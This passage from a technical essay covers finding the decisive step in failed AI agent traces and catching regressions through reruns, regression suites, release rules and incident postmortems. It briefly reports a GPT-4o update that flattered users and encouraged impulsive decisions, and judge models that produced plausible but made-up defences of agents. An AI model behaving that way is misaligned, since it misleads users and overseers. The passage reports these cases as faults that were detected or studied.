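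*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a decisive *set*, the smallest group of steps that, if corrected together, would produce the expected result. In this run the set contains two steps. The definition still assumes that a few steps account for the failure, and Rafi and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold when many errors interact. For example, an agent might open so many irrelevant orders that the refund policy drops out of its context, even though no single lookup is clearly a mistake.

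In other runs, correcting either of two steps would prevent the failure. Suppose the agent calculates a refund of $80 instead of $72, the refund tool warns that this is more than the customer paid, and the agent confirms it anyway. Under the earliest-error rule, the calculation is the decisive error. But the decisive error isn't always the best one to fix. The shop may prefer to fix the confirmation step, since that would also catch other wrong amounts.

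Sometimes the agent could not have avoided the failure. If the simulated customer gives the wrong postcode, the identity check can't succeed, and if the grader rejects a correct refund, the agent has made no error. Such faults are worth ruling out before searching for the step that caused the failure. *Verifying the Verifiers* presents AutoTriage, a judge that determines whether the agent or the task is at fault and can run code and tests in a copy of the environment. The best of nine configurations, GPT-5.2 Codex with full access, came close to human agreement, with a kappa of 0.833. Weaker models attributed failures to the task too often and produced plausible but made-up defences of the agent.

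### Asking a model to name the step

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed using language models to find the cause of a failure, which they call automated failure attribution. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed traces from 127 multi-agent systems. For each trace, a model has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. Of these traces, 126 come from teams of agents assembled by a program and have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand, and average 52 steps, with a maximum of 130.

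Three annotators labelled the traces by reading them. Depending on the annotator, they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of asking a model:

- *Whole trace at once.* The model reads everything and names an agent and a step.
- *Step by step.* The model sees the trace grow by one step at a time and decides each time whether the decisive error has just happened. The search ends at the first yes.
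- *Binary search.* The model decides which half of the trace contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. Even a trace of 130 steps takes at most eight decisions.

In these first tests, reading the whole trace was best for finding the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Going step by step was best for finding the step, with an average of only 14.2%. Deng and colleagues have since repeated the comparison on all 184 traces with newer models. These are the results for GLM-5.2:

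| Way of asking | Right agent | Right step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |

The newer model shows the same pattern. A model that reads the whole trace is good at identifying roughly what went wrong but bad at naming the exact step. The last column makes the results look better than they are, because it accepts any answer within three steps of the correct one, and that range can cover seven steps of a ten-step trace.

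GPT-4o was about as accurate as random guessing when it read the whole trace. In Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' tests, it found the right step in 14.8% of the short traces and 6.9% of the long ones. When Jin and colleagues picked steps at random, they were right on 16.4% and 5.8%.

### Methods that trace an error back

Later methods give the model more structure. AgentRx, which classifies a run by its earliest unrepaired failure, generates constraints for the task and checks each step against them. For the refund run, one constraint might be that the agent must open an order that has a return. Step 3 breaks this constraint. A judge receives this and any other violations, then names the decisive step. In Deng and colleagues' tests, AgentRx found the exact step in 36% to 40% of the traces, depending on the model.

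A constraint check can flag both an error and its consequences. FALAT, Rafi and colleagues' method, tries to separate them by working out how the steps depend on each other. It first has a model describe how the task should go, based on the request, the agents' roles, the tools and the wrong final answer. The model doesn't see the steps in between at this stage, so the agent's flawed reasoning can't mislead it. FALAT then summarises the trace at three levels of detail, picks out suspicious steps and labels the links between them. In the refund run, step 4 only follows up on step 3, so step 3 gets the blame. Other labels mark a step that introduces a new error, corrects an old one, or leads nowhere.

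FALAT keeps up to three candidate steps and asks the model whether correcting each one would produce the right answer. It doesn't rerun the agent to test these predictions. Finally, it compares the chosen step with its neighbours, because models tend to stick to an answer once they have chosen it. Leaving out the three-level summary lowered GPT-5.4-Mini's accuracy on the short traces by 10.3 percentage points, and leaving out the labelled links lowered it by 4.7 points.

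DeFA, from Deng and colleagues, also follows dependencies. It splits a long trace into segments and shows the model one segment in full, with summaries of the others. It builds one graph of which steps use earlier steps' results, and a second, starting from the suspicious steps, of where each error came from and what it affected. The second graph's links help the model make the final choice. When the researchers removed them but kept the same candidate steps, accuracy with GLM-5.2 fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

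A different group of methods uses a model's *hidden states*, the numbers it computes internally as it reads each step. SOAP, from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, learns from failed traces in which nobody has marked the decisive step. Most steps in a failed run are still ordinary, so the method looks for patterns that their hidden states share. A step that fits a selected group of these patterns poorly gets a high error score. To deal with downstream contamination, SOAP then passes part of the later scores back:

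new score = own score + γ × weighted average of the later steps' scores

The weights come from the model's attention, which indicates how much it uses an earlier step when processing a later one. γ is a number between 0 and 1. In the refund run, a high score at step 6 would raise the score of step 3. On the short traces, this adjustment raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6%. SOAP does need some labels, because the researchers chose γ and other settings using a fifth of the traces, with the decisive steps marked.

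Jin and colleagues' ReCast instead trains a small network on hidden states from failed runs with known decisive steps, and also measures how much each step differs from the average step in successful runs. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) use an even simpler classifier. Using the hidden states of a small Qwen model, it found the decisive step in 47.6% of the short traces, compared with 14.3% for the best method of prompting the same model. They conclude that models' hidden states contain information about the error that doesn't appear in their answers. But the classifier learned from labelled traces, so it may partly have learned where errors usually occur.

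### Whether the benchmark can rank the methods

These are the share of decisive steps that each method found on the two parts of Who&When:

| Method | Short traces | Long traces | Traces used for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FALAT | 46.0% | 29.1% | All |
| SOAP | 47.6% | 34.5% | Half |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% | All but two |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly | 52.4% | 35.7% | About half |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted directly | 46.0% | 39.3% | About half |

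FALAT's two figures come from different underlying models, MiniMax 2.5 for the short traces and DeepSeek V3.2 for the long ones. With MiniMax 2.5 for both, the figures would be 46.0% and 25.9%. DeFA isn't in the table because Deng and colleagues report only a combined figure for all 184 traces, 126 of which are short. On the same mix of traces, FALAT with MiniMax 2.5 would score about 40% and GPT-5.6 Terra about 47%, compared with DeFA's 49% to 53%.

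The prompted models in Zheng and colleagues' study do about as well as the specialised methods. A team that wants a first guess at which step caused a failure can therefore ask a strong current model.

Differences of a few points in this table could easily be due to chance. FALAT's 29.1% on 58 long traces has a 95% interval of about 19% to 42%. Claude Opus 4.8's percentages are consistent with a test of only 28 long traces, which would give an interval of about 24% to 58%.

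Results also depend on the test set-up. CHIEF, an older method that builds a graph of causes, found 10% to 17% of the decisive steps in the long traces when Rafi and colleagues tested it, 24% when Jin and colleagues did, and 2% to 15% when Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues did. The three groups ran it with different models, so a new method can look much better than CHIEF partly because of the model chosen for the comparison.

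The labels are another limitation. *DoVer* (2025) re-examined part of Who&When and found ambiguous cases, and even GPT-5 matched the labelled step only about 20% of the time. FALAT and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by about six of the 58 long traces, so a handful of doubtful labels could account for the gap. Who&When can distinguish a method that finds half of the errors from one that is barely better than guessing, but its labels aren't reliable enough to rank the methods in the table.

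For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experienced developers labeled failures by inspecting complete execution traces, including the tool calls. Together they reviewed every trace that any of them was unsure about, accepted a label only when all three agreed, and then checked samples of each other's work. This makes the labels more consistent, but three people can still agree on a correction that wouldn't have worked.

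Who&When Pro avoids the problem by inserting an error into a run at a known step. The inserted errors seem easier to find. In Deng and colleagues' text sample, DeFA found 76% to 80% of them, and a model that read the whole trace found 68% to 72%. But when Jin and colleagues had other models read whole traces from the same benchmark, those models found only 21% to 33%, so the scores also depend heavily on the set-up.

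Long traces remain hard for every method. On Who&When traces of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA with GLM-5.2 found the exact step only 17.2% of the time. Across all the traces, its list of candidates included the labelled step in 83.2% of cases, but DeFA chose that step in only 52.7%. The list is therefore more useful than the final choice to a developer who can test several candidates.

### Restoring, correcting and rerunning

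An intervention experiment tests directly whether a suspected step caused the failure. The harness restores the state just before the step, replaces the agent's action, lets the agent finish and grades the result as usual. *DoVer* automates this for multi-agent systems. It treats a model's diagnosis as a hypothesis, makes the change the hypothesis implies and observes the result.

The harness restores a state from a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of everything the rest of the run depends on. For the refund agent, that means the message history, the shop's database, the simulated customer's own history, the test clock and anything the tools store, such as an unfinished payment. If the harness saved no checkpoint, it can start from the task's original state and repeat the recorded tool calls up to step 2. It should compare each new result with the recorded one, since a tool that now returns a different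 result will produce a different starting point.

*DoVer* reports that adding checkpoints to the two agent systems it tested took considerable engineering effort. It predicts more difficulty with systems whose agents act without a common schedule or whose control code the developer can't access.

The correction should change as little as possible. In the refund run, the harness can replace `look_up_order(4480)` with `look_up_order(4471)` and let the agent continue from there. If the harness instead told the agent to refund $72 on order 4471, the run would succeed almost regardless of what had gone wrong, so the success wouldn't show whether step 3 caused the failure.

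Recorded tool results make reruns cheaper and remove one source of variation. As long as the agent makes the same calls as before, the harness can return the stored answers without running any tools. After a correction, however, the agent takes a new path, and the recording may no longer fit:

| What happens on the new path | Problem with the recording | What the harness can do |
|---|---|---|
| `read_policy("refunds")` | None, if the policy hasn't changed | Return the recorded text |
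| `look_up_order(4471)` | The original run never made this call | Query the restored database |
| `list_refunds(4471)` after a refund | A result from before the refund is now false | Query the restored database |
| The agent asks the customer a new question | The old reply answers a different question | Continue the simulated customer from its checkpoint |
| The agent opens a new web page | Nobody saved the page, and it may have changed | Use the live page and record the difference |

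The outdated result is the most dangerous. If the agent refunds $72 and then checks its work, a result recorded before the payment would show no refund, and the agent might pay again. The developer would see a double payment and conclude that the correction had made things worse, although the replay had caused the second payment.

Even a good correction can fail if the harness returns an error for a call that isn't in the recording. Some test systems have a language model invent the missing reply, but invented order details may contradict the real order. For the refund agent, it is safer to use recorded results only up to the checkpoint and run working test copies of the tools after it. Before testing a correction, the harness can also replay the original run unchanged, using the recorded model responses. If the replay doesn't end in the same database state as the original run, the restored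 environment is faulty and the experiment should wait until it is fixed.

An agent may also ignore a correction that comes as a message. *DoVer* has a judge record whether the agent carried out the intended change and whether it made progress on the task. These records help distinguish a wrong hypothesis from one the rerun never properly tested, though the judge can make mistakes. The tests covered web research and maths problems with GPT-4o and Qwen3 models, so they don't show how well the method works for agents that change databases.

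Reruns can also supply training data. AgenTracer corrects steps in failed runs and inserts errors into other runs, then uses the results to train a small model to identify the decisive step. In the published comparisons, this model found 37.3% of the decisive steps in the short Who&When traces and 20.7% in the long ones, so reruns are still needed to find the step that caused a failure.

Work on repairing agents gives another reason to test a diagnosis. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an agent repeatedly read failed runs and edit the scaffold of a coding agent. With each edit, it had to predict which of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 would improve and which would get worse. The next round of runs then tested the predictions:

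| Prediction | Share that came true | Share of actual changes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Task will improve | 33.7% (random: 6.5%) | 51.4% (random: 10.6%) |
| Task will get worse | 11.8% (random: 5.6%) | 11.1% (random: 5.4%) |

The agent's diagnoses were far better than guesses, but two thirds of the improvements it expected didn't happen, and it predicted only about one in nine of the tasks that got worse. Each task had only a few runs per round, so some of the changes in both directions will have been due to chance.

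### Why one successful rerun proves little

Suppose the developer corrects step 3 and reruns the refund agent once, and the customer gets $72. The agent might have succeeded without the correction, because after opening the wrong order it sometimes finds that no return has arrived and goes back to the search results. If this happens in 20% of runs, a useless correction would appear to work 20% of the time.

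The corrected runs therefore need a comparison group. The harness restores the same checkpoint, keeps the original call for order 4480 and lets the agent continue. Suppose 2 of 10 unchanged reruns succeed, compared with 8 of 10 corrected runs. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the correction makes no difference.

There are ten successes among the 20 reruns. If the correction had no effect, every way of distributing them would be equally likely, and there are C(20, 10) = 184,756 ways. The unchanged group gets exactly two successes in C(10, 2) × C(10, 8) = 2,025 of these, one success in 100 and none in 1. That makes 2,126. Counting equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles it, so

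p = 2 × 2,126 / 184,756 = 0.023.

The correction very probably helped, but the size of its effect is uncertain. The observed difference is 60 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 16 to 80. With only three reruns in each group, the p-value could not fall below 0.10, even if every rerun succeeded in one group and none did in the other.

If the developer runs this experiment on three steps, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.017, so a p-value of 0.023 no longer passes. The developer can use a few reruns to pick the most promising step and then repeat the experiment on that step with fresh runs.

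The comparison group has to keep the wrong action. If the harness restores the state before step 3 and lets the agent choose again, the agent may well open the right order. The group's success rate would then depend on how often the agent repeats the mistake as well as how often it recovers from it, which would make the correction look less effective than it is.

Letting the agent choose again is useful for a different purpose, finding the step without having to guess at a correction. The harness can restart the run from several points and count the successes. Here are invented results for 20 reruns from each point:

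| Steps kept from the failed run | Successes in 20 reruns |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | 15 |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 14 |
| Steps 1 to 3 | 4 |
| Steps 1 to 4 | 5 |
| Steps 1 to 5 | 3 |

The success rate falls from 70% to 20% once the reruns include step 3. The other differences are small enough to be chance. On a long trace, the developer could test the middle first and then move to the half where the rate drops. A trace of 130 steps would then need only a handful of restart points. This search works best when one step causes most of the drop. If the success rate falls a little at each of ten steps, the decline will be gradual and no single step will stand out as the cause.

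Comparing ordinary repeated runs takes even less work, because it needs no checkpoints. FAMAS, a method Deng and colleagues mention, looks for suspicious steps in the variation between repeated runs. If every run that opened order 4480 failed and nearly every other run succeeded, the lookup is an obvious candidate for the cause. But runs that opened the wrong order may also differ in other ways, such as having skipped the search. Separating these explanations requires an intervention.

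### When a correction helps for another reason

Correcting a step can make reruns succeed clearly more often than unchanged ones even when the original error came earlier. In this example, the error happened at step 3, but the developer could replace the refusal at step 6 with a second look at the search results. Most of those reruns would succeed because the agent would find order 4471. To establish that a step is the *earliest* error, the developer also has to examine the steps before it.

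A correction can also work because it gives the agent extra help. Suppose the harness inserts the message "Check that this is the order the customer returned." The message may make the agent more careful in general, so it might have helped at any step. The developer can test this by adding an uninformative message of the same length to the comparison runs, and by trying the helpful message elsewhere in the trace. Replacing only the wrong tool call avoids most of the problem.

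A failed correction is just as ambiguous, because the replacement may have been wrong or a second error may have ruined the run later. If the developer corrects step 3 and the payment service then goes down, the customer still gets no money, although step 3 was a real mistake. The developer can usually tell which happened by reading the corrected runs. If there was a second error, the developer can correct both steps together to test whether they form a decisive set.

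After finding the decisive step, the developer also has to work out why the agent went wrong there. The agent may have opened order 4480 because of the prompt's instruction to start with the most recent purchase, or because it tends to choose the last item in a list. The developer can test the second explanation by restoring the state after step 2, swapping the two orders in the search results and sampling the next action many times. If the agent now usually opens order 4471, the position in the list matters, and the shop could change the search tool to put returned items in a separate field. If it still opens order 4480, the developer can undo the swap and test the first explanation by removing the line about recent purchases from the prompt.

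## Catching regressions before and after release

Suppose the shop puts returned items in a separate field of the search results, and the refund agent now opens the right order for the customer with two lamps. A later change to the prompt, tools or model could bring the old mistake back. A *regression* happens when an agent can no longer do something after a change that it could do before.

### From a failed run to a permanent test

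The failed run can become a test task, as the $80 refund did. The developer first runs the old version of the agent on the task to confirm that the failure recurs. It helps to write two variants, one with the returned lamp first in the search results and one with it last, so that a future version can't pass by always picking the first item.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) recommends keeping such a task in a small suite that runs before every code change while the developer works on the repair. Once the repair goes in, the task moves permanently into the protected set that every release has to pass. The team can retire a task after a review, for example because the refund policy has changed, but it can't drop a failing task to get a release out.

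The small suite holds 5% to 15% of all tasks. It includes every safety task, every task for the rule the developer is changing, previously fixed failures, and a sample of ordinary requests. It uses the same model as the live agent, since a cheaper model may follow instructions differently. Song proposes this method but doesn't test it in a controlled experiment.

### Capability suites and regression suites

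Anthropic distinguishes a *capability suite*, which contains tasks the agent often fails, from a *regression suite*, which contains tasks it should pass nearly every time. The capability suite's score has room to rise, and a drop in the regression suite's score is a sign that something has broken. When the agent becomes reliable at a capability task, the task "graduates" to the regression suite. For example, if the shop's agent used to get 30% of gift-card refunds right and now gets 99% right, those tasks should move.

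The two suites need separate scores. Suppose the shop has 100 regression tasks with a 99% success rate and 50 capability tasks with a 30% success rate, for an overall score of 76%. A new version scores 94% on the regression tasks and 42% on the capability tasks. The overall score rises to 77%, even though the agent now fails five more regression tasks than before.

A suite with a score near 100% is *saturated* and can no longer show improvement. A new model that halved the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% would pass, on average, only half a task more out of 100. Anthropic cites Qodo, a code review company that was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo had tested the model on writing code in a single attempt, which didn't reveal its gains on longer tasks, so the company built a new set of agent tests. The shop would need harder requests too, such as returning two of the five items in an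 order paid for with a discount code and a gift card.

### Choosing a release rule

A regression suite that requires every task to pass can block most harmless releases. If each of 100 tasks succeeds 99% of the time, an unchanged agent passes all of them with probability 0.99^100, or 37%. The suite would therefore block 63% of harmless releases, and developers would soon learn to rerun it until it passed.

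A better rule allows a few failures. The probability that an unchanged agent fails at least five of the 100 tasks is

1 − Σ C(100, i) × 0.01^i × 0.99^(100 − i), summed over i = 0 to 4,

which is about 0.3%. Blocking at five failures therefore almost never raises a false alarm, but it misses many real regressions:

| Success rate on each task | Every task must pass: releases blocked | Block at five failures: releases blocked |
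|---|---|---|
| 99% (no change) | 63% | 0.3% |
| 98% | 87% | 5% |
| 97% | 95% | 18% |
| 95% | 99% | 56% |
| 93% | Over 99% | 84% |
| 90% | Over 99% | 98% |

An agent that fails three times as often as before gets through 82% of the time. The shop also has to measure its current agent before choosing a threshold, because if its true success rate is 97% rather than 99%, the five-failure rule blocks 18% of harmless releases.

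The rule does worse when a change breaks a single kind of request. If one task stops working completely and the others stay at 99%, the release still gets through 98% of the time. Even if all four gift-card tasks stop working, it gets through 38% of the time. The shop can catch such cases by rerunning each failed task five times and also blocking the release if any task fails at least two of its reruns. This takes about five extra runs per harmless release and adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the false alarms. It always catches a task that has stopped working completely. If a task has dropped to 50%, the check still misses it 59% of the time, mostly because the task passes its first run and is never rerun.

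*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when there are too few runs to tell whether the success rate has fallen by more than a chosen margin. Detecting a 10-point drop on one scenario takes about 100 runs, so a single check of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000 with complex runs at $5 to $15 each. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 runs cost $227, or about 3 cents each, so a team with a cheap agent can afford far more testing. Stopping as soon as the evidence was strong enough reduced the number of runs by 78%.

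For safety rules, Song requires all three to five runs of each task to pass. A payment without an identity check is a serious fault even if it happens only once in 100 runs, so a single failure justifies an alarm. But 100 clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 3%. Building such rules into the refund tool is safer, and Song also recommends enforcing them outside the model.

Some companies don't want to rely on automated tests alone. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on a VentureBeat survey of organisations that use autonomous agents. In August, 56% of respondents either allowed some changes to live systems based on automated evaluations, without human review, or were preparing to do so within a year. The figure was 75% in July, though such a large drop in one month may partly reflect differences in who responded.

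### What live use adds

A regression suite covers only the requests that somebody thought to include. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 refund requests a day and its agent handles 95% of them correctly. It has several ways to find out what the suite misses:

| Method | Delay | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Staff read 100 random traces a week | Up to a week | A fault in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of not being in the sample |
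| Customers report problems | Minutes for a rude message, about a week for a missing refund | Customers who received too much, or who gave up |
| Staged release: the new version handles 5% of requests at first | Days | A fault in 1% of requests has a 60% chance of not occurring on the first day |
| A/B test: each version handles a random half | About two days to detect a 3-point drop, 16 days for a 1-point drop | Anything the chosen measure doesn't capture |

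Live runs also have no stored answer to compare with. Code can recalculate the correct refund from the order and the policy, but it can't detect whether the agent misunderstood what the customer wanted. Song recommends checking every live run against the written rules and grouping the runs that don't resemble any existing test. A large group may point to a new kind of request that needs its own tests.

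An advantage of an A/B test is that both versions serve the same customers in the same week. Companies now sell software for such tests, including a product covered in InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) that compares versions of an agent on live traffic. The result depends on what the test measures. If the shop measured customer satisfaction, a version that refunded $80 for the lamp would probably beat one that refunded $72.

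According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The offline tests generally looked good and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model, but no pre-release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release, and has since decided that concerns from hands-on testing can block a release even when the A/B results are good.

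### Changes that nobody announced

An agent can regress even when its developers haven't released a new version. For example, a payment service it calls may rename a field, or the model's provider may change the model without changing its name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the term "silent updates" for undisclosed changes that materially affect behaviour. These can be changes to the model's weights, a safety filter, a system prompt or the rule that decides which model answers a request.

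A study examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All offered identifiers with a version or date, but only five documented one that customers could use to pin a fixed version. Only two published a central list of which version each general name currently referred to. DeepSeek, for instance, has kept the name `deepseek-chat` since May 2024 but replaced the model behind it several times. None of the nine published enough information for an outsider to verify that the model in service was the one in its safety evaluations.

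Users can detect some changes to a model from outside the provider. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for over four months (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). They requested one token and the probabilities of the most likely tokens, then tested whether the average probabilities had shifted. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 services, and 34 of the changes involved open-weight models. At GPT-4.1's prices, monitoring one service this way costs about 14 cents a year. However, only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the model's ordinary output and demonstrates it on 131 services from 34 providers.

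These methods detect that a model has changed, but a change doesn't show that refunds have got worse. To find that out, the shop can run its regression suite every night, even when it has released nothing. With the five-failure rule, an unchanged agent would cause about one false alarm a year, compared with about 230 if every task had to pass. The rule often misses a small drop on a single night, but repeated runs make it more likely to be caught. A lasting drop in the pass rate from 99% to 97% has an 18% chance of triggering an alarm on a given night and a 76% chance within a week.

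If the provider announces a change in advance, the shop can test it first. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic checks that block a model update until it meets the customer's standards. Song treats a forced move to a new model like any other release, with the same tests.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

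| Start | Change | Purpose | Effect | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort of medium instead of high | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March | Removal of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | Faster, cheaper restarts | Through a bug, the removal repeated on every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive | 10 April |
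| 16 April | Instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in final answers | Less wordy output | Worse coding | 20 April |

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but found the reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. At first, neither its employees' use of the agent nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

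The three changes reached users for different reasons. Anthropic's internal tests did pick up some effect from the change in reasoning effort, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that they caught none of the three problems. The tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, along with much shorter waits, and the company judged the trade worthwhile. Its users disagreed. Tests can measure both quality and waiting time, but somebody still has to decide how much quality to give up for a shorter wait.

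The second change contained an ordinary programming error that appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so it got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and employees' daily use. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the agent displayed its reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even in the public version. Confirming the cause took more than a week.

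Anthropic believes the same bug explains separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Each time the software removed old reasoning, it could no longer reuse the stored computation for the conversation so far. An unexpected rise in cost per run can therefore be an early sign of a fault that no quality test has found. The refund agent could hit a similar bug if a customer went to lunch mid-conversation. A test could check for this by moving its clock forward 61 minutes before the customer's next message.

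Anthropic had tested the brevity instruction for several weeks without finding a regression. During the investigation, it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. Anthropic gives no margin of error, and one bad result among many evaluations can be due to chance, though the same drop in two models makes that less likely. A drop this small is easy to miss. A fall from 99% to 96% on the shop's 100 tasks would go undetected under the five-failure rule 63% of the time.

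Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to test the effect of individual lines. Changes that might make the agent less capable will get a longer trial period, more evaluations and a gradual release. More employees will use the exact public version. This should help in general, but it might not have exposed the idle-session bug, which Anthropic missed even when it tested public versions. Better code review might have caught it. Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic later gave it the faulty code and the related repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

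### The September 2025 incident

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a similar episode from seven months earlier, when three overlapping bugs affected the systems that run its models. From 5 August 2025, one bug sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third sometimes made the software overlook the most probable next token.

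Anthropic's usual checks, including benchmarks and a first release to a small group, didn't stop these bugs. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, which hid the damage. Privacy rules also limited when engineers could read the conversations that went wrong. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing of its live systems. Such tests can catch requests that go to the wrong server, but the faults of 2026 were in Claude Code itself. A test would have had to use the public version, leave a session idle for an hour and then continue it.

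### Complaints and measurements

In both incidents, users noticed problems that Anthropic's tests had missed. Anthropic says the 2026 fixes were possible because people sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. Some users also took their own measurements. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first.

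Noticing a decline is easier than explaining it. In reply to the analysis, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team wrote on Hacker News (as bcherny) that one suspected change, a setting that hid the model's reasoning, affected only the display. Complaints alone also couldn't have shown that there were three causes, since a user whose agent forgets things can't tell whether it is reasoning less or has lost its earlier reasoning.

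*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a similar case at OpenAI. Complaints about Codex increased in the autumn of 2025, although the team saw no evidence of a decline, either when using it themselves or in the main product figures. OpenAI moved all its employees to the public setup and linked each user report to the hardware that had handled the request. It found several problems but no single large fault. Evaluations on each type of hardware showed that some older machines did slightly worse, and other evaluations showed that quality fell each time the agent summarised a long conversation. A bug that made the model switch languages in mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Targeted tests ruled out web search and two months of prompt changes as causes.

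If complaints about the refund agent rise after three changes in a month, the shop can turn the complaints into tasks and run them on four versions of the agent: the current one, and three that each have one change undone. Undoing changes one at a time is more informative than adding them one at a time to the old version, because a change may do harm only when combined with the others. Anthropic says its brevity instruction hurt coding in combination with other prompt changes, and OpenAI suspects that several updates to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic when combined, though each had looked beneficial alone.
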